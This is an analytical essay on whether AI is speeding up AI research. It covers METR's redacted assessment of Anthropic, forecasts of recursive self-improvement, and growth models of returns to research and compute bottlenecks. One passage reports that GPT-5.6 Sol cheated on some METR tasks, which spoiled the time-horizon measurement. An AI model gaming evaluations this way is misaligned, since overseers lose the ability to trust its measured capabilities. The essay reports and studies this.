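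Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold anything that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

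METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), which reported on the assessment, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress could attract investors, while evidence that the company had crossed a safety threshold could worry them.

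A doubling in the pace of research would cross Anthropic's AI research threshold if it were plausibly due in large part to automation. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

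METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. In early November, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets the evidence as showing that it already had.

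### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra argues that for AI to have doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. In the earlier example, where training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, doubling the pace means that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If training compute still triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress is now two to three times as fast as before, allowing for uncertainty about how much progress has accelerated and how much of that is due to AI.

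Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute follows its earlier trend, progress rises only with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. The figure refers to researchers working ten times as fast, which is more valuable than having ten times as many of them.

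Anthropic's staff have informally reported about a twelvefold gain from internal models. This is strikingly close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is fairly weak support because the calculation depends on a very simple model and staff estimates have been wrong before.

Other observers dispute how much of the acceleration AI labour explains. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

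L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or artificial, and C is experimental compute. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing them. If L and C grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55 per cent of the gain, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 is 44. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

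This argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and a public figure for its experimental compute would be a better test. It also depends on the definition of AI's share. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made them worth buying, the whole gain would disappear without AI. But a regulator could still slow the process by limiting the chips, as Tadepalli concludes.

### What tests can still measure

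METR's time horizon used to offer a simpler comparison. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of twelve hours. Anthropic says the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. But when METR tested Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few tasks longer than that.

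GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, was even harder to measure because it cheated on some tasks. After METR (2026) discarded the attempts in which it cheated, no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (less than two working days to more than five working years). METR did not consider this estimate reliable, so it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

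Other tests are also reaching their limits, and a test that every new model passes cannot show how much better the newest one is. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the top of the scale fifteen months later. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had also begun to saturate by August. As a result, Anthropic became less confident in its judgment that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

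OpenAI built the RSI Index to test these abilities directly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent on it, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the tasks come from real AI research and include debugging research systems, speeding up chip code, running machine learning experiments and improving another model. The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of another model, Luna, on its own after a fairly vague instruction. That is closer to building a successor than most benchmark tasks are, although Luna is smaller than the model that trained it.

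The index is internal to OpenAI, so other developers cannot run it on their own models. A single combined score also does not show whether a model has become better at choosing experiments or only at fixing broken code. A score of 57.9 per cent does not mean that a model is more than halfway to replacing a researcher. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that Sol did not reach even the company's High threshold for self-improvement, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached four months later.

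### Whether research taste is still missing

Most of this evidence concerns work whose goals were set by someone else. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals, in both engineering and research. METR's central estimate has the same limitation, because AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks and METR is uncertain how far this reflects broader ability.

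In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. If they are right about the chasm, benchmark scores could keep rising at twice the old rate while AI progressed much more slowly towards being able to run a research programme.

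Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Inventions on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. Progress could therefore speed up even if Claude never acquired good taste. Anthropic also suggests that taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and then learns, as happened with explaining jokes. It cites as evidence the rise from 51 to 64 per cent in the test of next steps.

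The reply is convincing about acceleration. METR's estimate of doubled progress comes from a period when people still chose the directions, so AI systems evidently did not need good taste to have a large effect. The reply is less convincing about replacing researchers altogether. Incremental research also requires judgment, because every test uses computing power that another test could have used. When agents can propose thousands of plausible small changes, someone has to decide which ones are worth an expensive full-scale trial. Anthropic already has a version of this problem. Its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck.

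Anthropic concedes that the judgment separating a great researcher from a competent one may not emerge from more computing power and data. Its test of next steps cannot resolve this, because choosing what to do next in a debugging session is a much smaller decision than choosing what a team should study for a year. A better test would give AI systems and experienced researchers the same list of proposed projects and the same compute budget, let each choose, and compare the results months later. Such comparisons would be slow and expensive, and would yield only a few data points a year. Developers face the same obstacle when they try to train a model in research taste.

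### When researchers expect the threshold

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI systems would develop from assistants into autonomous developers of AI, but disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. The interviews were published in March 2026 but took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

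Recent forecasts are mostly for 2027 or 2028, but they are not all about the same event. In a post of 4 May 2026, quoted by the brokerage Futu, Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. He has elsewhere described this as a model fully training its successor. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it wants that system to work under human supervision, so the company could meet its target without achieving what Clark describes. A company target is also weaker evidence than a forecast, although OpenAI did reach its research intern target on time by its own measurements.

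The earliest dates come from extending current trends. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading research there by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra's naive extrapolation is even faster and implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both assume that the trend will continue through the parts of research that AI currently does worst. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) supports that assumption, reporting that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The details of METR's bottleneck analysis are redacted.

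Some forecasters have underestimated the recent pace. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, and Mowshowitz puts current progress several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario.

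## Whether each round brings more or less than the last

The forecasts of nearly full automation by the end of 2027 extend a trend that comes largely from AI taking over work that people used to do. That source of speed runs out once AI does all the work, and the pace then depends on how much each AI system helps to develop the next one. Progress speeds up if each new system finds the next improvement sooner than the last one did, and slows down if improvements get harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them.

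### Yudkowsky's reactor and Chollet's straight line

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated it with a nuclear reactor. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which then releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows without further help if k is above 1. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons still doubled every two minutes.

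If the AI counterpart of k is below 1, Yudkowsky calls the result an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain of the same size in performance needs exponentially more computing, so a self-improving AI soon gains almost nothing, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve only a little more than one would. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually adds to an economy that already grows by reinvesting what it produces, and people have some time to react. If it is far above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories, an intelligence explosion follows.

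Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection is blind and worked in much the same way throughout, yet the fossil record shows no sign that each further improvement to our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the last. A mind that got better at improving itself should therefore improve faster and faster. Yudkowsky admits that the record is hard to quantify. It is also fairly indirect evidence about AI, because the problems that were hard for evolution may not be the ones that are hard for engineers.

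François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, reached the opposite conclusion in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that civilisation is already a self-improving system and advances at a roughly steady pace. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a reply to the essay, quotes his conclusion that such systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview on the AI Podcast, Chollet explained that when people improve one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck. In his blog post *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that science also advances linearly, although the number of scientists grows exponentially and each generation builds on earlier results. He concluded that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless people gave it exponentially more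 computing power, and that even then its progress might only be linear.

The essay drew several replies, including *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* answers that civilisation's progress has already been exponential. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains a better answer. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in its own equivalents of both. The history Chollet cites is a poor guide to AI because it lacks this kind of reinvestment. But that doesn't show that such reinvestment would be enough to make each round of improvement bring more than the last.

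Part of the disagreement is about units. According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, chess programs have improved in a nearly straight line for over thirty years on the Elo scale, where a player 100 points ahead should win about 64 per cent of the time. Over the same period, their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms grew exponentially. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* and treated 100 Elo points as worth about as much as a doubling of computing power. On that conversion, a steady gain in Elo points and an exponential gain in efficiency are the same progress measured on different scales.

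For recursive self-improvement (RSI), the relevant scale measures how much research the improved system can do. If doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers, the exponential scale is the right one, even if test scores rise in a straight line.

### A model of progress and difficulty

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the balance with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

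If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed then rises by half again, to four and a half, the four copies finish the next doubling in just over a month. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of AI systems writing them, which doubles each time, and slows down if it grows faster.

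The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for this balance in 1995, to describe technology in the whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive that labour is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at once usually achieve less than twice as much. With λ = 0.6, doubling L makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

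If the number of human researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, the percentage growth of efficiency (A) slows as A rises. To keep it steady, research effort (L) has to grow, which is the pattern Chollet noticed in science. At a steady rate, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the return to research, r. With r = 2, research effort that grows by 10 per cent a year sustains efficiency growth of about 20 per cent a year.

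When AI does the research, L depends on A. Let K be a fixed amount of compute for running artificial researchers. Twice the efficiency means twice as many of them, so L = K·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is δ K^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1, this rate rises as A rises, even if nobody adds chips. At r = 1 the rate is constant, so growth is exponential, and below 1 the rate falls. Ord uses r for the exponent of A before the division, 1+λ−β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but usually differs from it elsewhere.

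Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table applies this to two values of β, with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of six months.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 1 (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times as long | 1.32 times as long |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 7.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 73 months |
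| All ten doublings | about 45 months | about 282 months |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. This takes less than four years with β = 0.5 and more than 23 years with β = 1. As with Chalmers's two sequences, the first step is the same, so the first doubling takes equally long in both cases. The second doubling differs by little more than two months, and an unlucky training run could easily hide that difference.

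The column for β = 0.5 also bears on another of Yudkowsky's predictions, that a self-improving mind would either get stuck without outside help or break through into a fast explosion, with only a narrow border between the two. With r = 1.2, however, each doubling is only 7 per cent shorter than the last. Ten doublings take 45 months, compared with 60 at a constant pace, which is noticeably faster but hardly explosive, even though the process is past the threshold the whole time. Taken literally, the equation would give infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years, but most of the growth would come near the end.

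The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but λ also affects how strongly. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last if no work is duplicated (λ = 1), and 76 per cent as long if λ = 0.6.

Progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles out. Forethought considers a case where r = 0.7, no work is duplicated and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. Forethought considers this very roughly comparable to a year's progress in the best AI systems at the time of its report, including progress from extra chips. People would have to cope with that much progress just after AI had taken over AI research, even if progress slowed in later years.

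### Estimates of the return to research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) studied the American economy and several industries, and found that steady progress needed more and more research. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27. Their own central estimate was 0.32. If AI research followed the same pattern and no work were duplicated, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last, and self-improvement would peter out almost immediately.

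Erdil and colleagues re-examined these data and found them weak. Productivity and research effort both rose smoothly over the period, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. The data cover 66 years but are only about as useful as three independent observations for separating the effects of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

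They then estimated r for several kinds of software. The table shows their results, a figure for the American economy, and two figures for computer hardware that Forethought takes from an earlier report by Davidson.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 (Erdil and colleagues) or 0.32 (Bloom and colleagues) | Standard error 0.06 on the lower figure, assuming that research has some effect |
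| Stockfish chess program, 2013–2024 | Test games run by its developers | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors publishing in the field | 1.4 | 90% range 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors publishing in the field | 1.6 | 90% range 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | Authors publishing in the field | 3.5 | 90% range 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors publishing in the field | 1.1 | 90% range 0.2–3.1 |
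| Computer hardware | Cumulative research spending | About 7 historically, about 5 for graphics chips in 2006–2022 | Possibly somewhat too high |

Most of the central estimates for software are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above it. For the four fields measured by the number of published authors, Erdil and colleagues had just one figure each for the average pace of progress, so their starting assumptions influence the estimates. The data for Stockfish are much better, and its central estimate is below 1. Simply dividing one growth rate by the other can mislead, since Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full statistical model.

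The hardware figures help to explain why an explosion is not ruled out by the fact that "ideas are getting harder to find". Steady progress in chips has needed more and more research, so β is above zero. But the cost of computing halved five to seven times for every doubling of cumulative research spending, so r was far above 1. There was no explosion because people did most of the research, and better chips did not produce more people. A critic who predicts that automated AI research will fizzle out has to show that β is greater than λ, not just that β is above zero.

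Forethought adjusts estimates like these, most of which cover only the efficiency of training and leave out improvements such as better scaffolds and faster ways of running a model. It thinks these improvements could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that entirely new capabilities could plausibly double it again, giving a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers made the past gains while their computing power was growing, and the extra experiments this allowed probably account for some of those gains. With hardware held fixed, Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2.

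Forethought concludes that a software-only explosion is "at least decently likely". This seems reasonable, but the adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their ranges also fall on both sides of 1. They warn that the available measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect.

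The data also don't match the model. In the step L = K·A, A must be the efficiency of running AI systems, since that determines how many artificial researchers fit on the same chips, but most of the AI estimates measure the efficiency of training them. Forethought thinks both have been doubling about every six months, which would make one a fair substitute for the other, but they could diverge. A new training method that halved the compute needed to train a system, but not the compute needed to run it, would not add any artificial researchers, though it could still help by letting the company train more capable ones.

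### From efficiency to capability

Cunningham and colleagues include more capable researchers in their version of the model, which they express in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. If 1 per cent more flour lets a bakery make 0.5 per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread to flour is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if 1 per cent more bread raises the bakery's income by 0.8 per cent, 1 per cent more flour raises it by 0.4 per cent.

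Their chain runs from algorithmic efficiency to AI capability, from capability to research effort, and from research effort back to efficiency. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1.

In September 2026 they filled in rough values. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year, as had the number of staff and chips. To link efficiency to capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop breaks even when each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, so each ECI point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent.

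Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit then, and used the fourfold gain from Anthropic's later staff survey as the current benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, since staff tend to overestimate their gains and labour is only one part of research effort. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

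This is consistent with METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing then, and the threshold is about what would happen if they stopped growing. AI can therefore speed up a company's progress a great deal while the company still needs more people and chips to keep accelerating.

The figure of 9 per cent is an average over a year and a half, and the most recent points may have raised productivity much more than the early ones. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. For the average to meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise at least about tenfold over all 16 points. Anthropic's staff have since informally reported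 about a twelvefold gain, but with internal models more capable than Opus 4.8, so that gain is spread over more points.

The result also depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the published estimates they list range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and everything else stays the same, r is about 2 and the threshold falls from the 9 per cent per point they calculated to about 7 per cent. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. That would lower r and raise the threshold.

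The link from efficiency to capability is better measured, but the figure of 4.5 points comes from models that used more training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise scores in the same way. Research they cite suggests that past algorithmic improvements have helped large models more than small ones. If so, better algorithms might raise capability by less than expected once compute stopped growing.

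Given this much uncertainty, the calibration is most useful for deciding what companies should measure. A company could estimate the decisive number directly by giving one group of researchers its newest model and a similar group the previous one, then comparing how much useful research each group completed.

### Several loops at once

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it with help from another loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, April 2026) develops a general theory of sectors linked in this way. Cunningham and colleagues apply the theory to algorithms for training AI and algorithms for running it. Better training algorithms produce AIs that are better at research, and those AIs improve both kinds of algorithm. Better algorithms for running AI let a company run more of those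 AIs on the same chips, which also helps improve both kinds.

Suppose each sector has an own-loop strength of 0.8, so that when training algorithms become 1 per cent better, their further improvement speeds up by only 0.8 per cent. This is 0.2 short of the threshold of 1, so percentage growth in either sector alone would slow down. Now suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either sector also speeds up improvement in the other by 0.3 per cent. Percentage growth then accelerates in both, because the product of the two cross-effects (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is greater than the product of the two shortfalls (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the cross-effects were only 0.1, their product would be 0.01 and growth in both sectors would slow down.

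For more than two sectors, Davidson and colleagues put the strength of each sector's effect on each other sector into a table, or matrix. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network reinforces itself, and growth accelerates when it is above 1. In the example, it is 1.1 with the stronger cross-effects and 0.9 with the weaker ones.

The same method can include economic feedback. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. If the research loop supplied 0.6 of the strength needed for acceleration, these economic loops could supply the other 0.4. They could even sustain acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. An estimate of r alone could therefore suggest that progress would slow when the combined system was speeding up. However, the economic loops are probably slower, because people have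 to build the chips, data centres and power supplies. Cunningham and colleagues note that including these loops requires five more elasticities, several of which nobody has measured well.

They think the feedback loop from running more AI researchers is currently weak, because the agents in METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Better agents could make more progress before levelling off, which would strengthen the loop.

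### Gain against growing difficulty

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, returns to a single number much like Yudkowsky's k. Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. For AI it is

R = χa/σ,

where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. In the simple model above, where nothing is lost on the way and an improvement takes effect immediately, R is the same as r.

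Suppose an improvement could make research 30 per cent more productive, but half of that benefit is lost because human reviewers can't keep up, some experiments have to wait for chips, and some good ideas never make it into the next model. The remaining gain is 15 per cent. If the next improvement is 10 per cent harder to find, R is 1.5 and the gains grow from one round to the next. If reviewers become so overloaded that only 30 per cent of the benefit gets through, the gain is 9 per cent, R is 0.9 and the gains shrink. The AI systems are equally capable in both cases, so a laboratory could raise R above 1 by improving its review process, without training a better model.

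Burtsev's model separates the speed of progress from its tendency to amplify itself. A company that doubles its research budget may progress much faster, but in the basic model the benefits and the difficulties both arrive faster in the same proportion, so R does not change. A company can also pass R = 1 while its progress still looks ordinary. Benchmark scores alone cannot identify the threshold, for the same reason that the first doubling did not distinguish β = 0.5 from β = 1. The amplification also takes time to show, because each improvement benefits later research only after a delay.

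The amplification can be temporary. As researchers use up the possibilities of one approach to AI, σ rises until R falls below 1 again. A major new idea, such as a different kind of network, could open up more possibilities and restart the amplification. Burtsev illustrates this with simulations that begin in 2026. Without any feedback from AI to research, it takes 24 years to reach artificial general intelligence and another 72 to reach superintelligence. If the feedback always stays below the threshold, the same steps take about 21 and 53 years. If it is briefly a little above the threshold, they take 13 and 12 years, even though R falls below 1 well before the first step is complete. With the strongest feedback, they take four and a half years and less than six months.

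Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the positions of both milestones for illustration, so the results are not forecasts. They show that crossing the threshold matters less than it might seem. In his examples, feedback that stays below the threshold still brings superintelligence 22 years closer, and a short period above it has lasting effects.

Burtsev also applies the model to groups of laboratories that learn from one another's papers, software and staff. Every laboratory can have an R below 1 while the group as a whole is above it, just as linked sectors can accelerate together. In one simulation, three such laboratories that share a lot get from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that share less take 6.1 years, although they put more effort into research and one of them starts with an R of exactly 1. The thresholds that Anthropic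 and OpenAI have set could miss this kind of acceleration if each company measured only what its own AI systems contributed to its own research.

### The assumptions that matter most

The simple model represents improvements in AI as increases in the number of AI researchers. When A doubles, a company gets twice as many researchers of the same quality, and having more of them is never equivalent to having a smarter one. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and points out that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. He considers the simple model something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

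Yudkowsky would expect the difference to be large. He thinks better minds matter more than faster or larger ones, which in turn matter more than having more of them, since no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a human scientist. This is a good reason to think the simple model underestimates what smarter AI could do, but it is less informative about r, because nobody knows how much harder it is to make an AI researcher smarter than to make it cheaper. Ord's lower bound holds only if extra researchers remain useful, which depends on whether they have enough computing power for their experiments.

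The other important assumption is that r stays constant as AI improves. It can't stay constant forever, because r must fall to zero at the physical limit on what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought argues that this limit is unlikely to lie just above the first systems that can automate AI research. Developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be a lot of room to make training more efficient. If so, the sooner AI takes over the research, the more improvements will remain to be found, and the more likely it is that r will still be above 1 at that point.

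## What else could hold the process back: compute, data and the parts AI does badly

In the simplest form of the growth equation, research effort consists only of labour, so adding artificial researchers always speeds up progress. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, data to train models on and, so far, people to check the results. In the 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 and data in five. If AI multiplies research labour a hundredfold while the number of chips stays fixed, how much progress speeds up depends on how far labour can replace compute.

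### When extra researchers stop helping

Economists call two inputs complements if each is of little use without the other, and substitutes if more of one can readily make up for less of the other. Suppose testing an idea takes one researcher and 1,000 chips for a week, and neither can replace the other. A company with 50 researchers and 50,000 chips tests 50 ideas a week. With 5,000 artificial researchers and the same chips for experiments, it still tests 50. But if the extra researchers can predict which ideas will fail, their labour saves compute, and researchers and chips are partly substitutes.

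The elasticity of substitution measures this. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The table shows how total research effort grows when labour increases and experimental compute stays fixed, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

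| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, adding labour can at most double research effort, and the first tenfold increase in labour brings most of that gain. If the elasticity is 1, there is no such limit, but each tenfold increase in labour only roughly triples research effort.

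Cotra and Tadepalli both assume an elasticity of 1 in the formulas they apply to Anthropic. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55 for labour, progress on fixed chips keeps accelerating only if the return to research exceeds about 1.8 (1 divided by 0.55), rather than 1. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 already allows for fixed hardware, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.8 threshold.

### What the company data show

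Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from AI companies' past use of compute and staff. Compute has become much cheaper relative to staff, so companies should have shifted heavily towards compute if the two are substitutes, or kept using them in similar proportions if they are complements. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, the price of compute from chip rental rates, and training compute from Epoch AI's estimates.

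When they measured compute in raw operations, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that labour can readily replace compute. When they measured it instead by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and large experiments almost perfect complements.

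The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, and a company with a constant staff buys 300 times as much of it for research. If compute is measured in operations, a tenfold fall in price has led to a 300-fold rise in use, as one would expect of a good substitute. But suppose the largest models have also grown, so that a full-size experiment now needs 300 times as much compute. Each experiment then costs 30 times as much as before, yet the company still runs just as many, and people usually accept a price rise like that only for something they can't replace.

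In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether progress can keep accelerating depends almost entirely on which of the two analyses is right. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates when the return to research is above 1, the same condition as before. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But if ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed human staff could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

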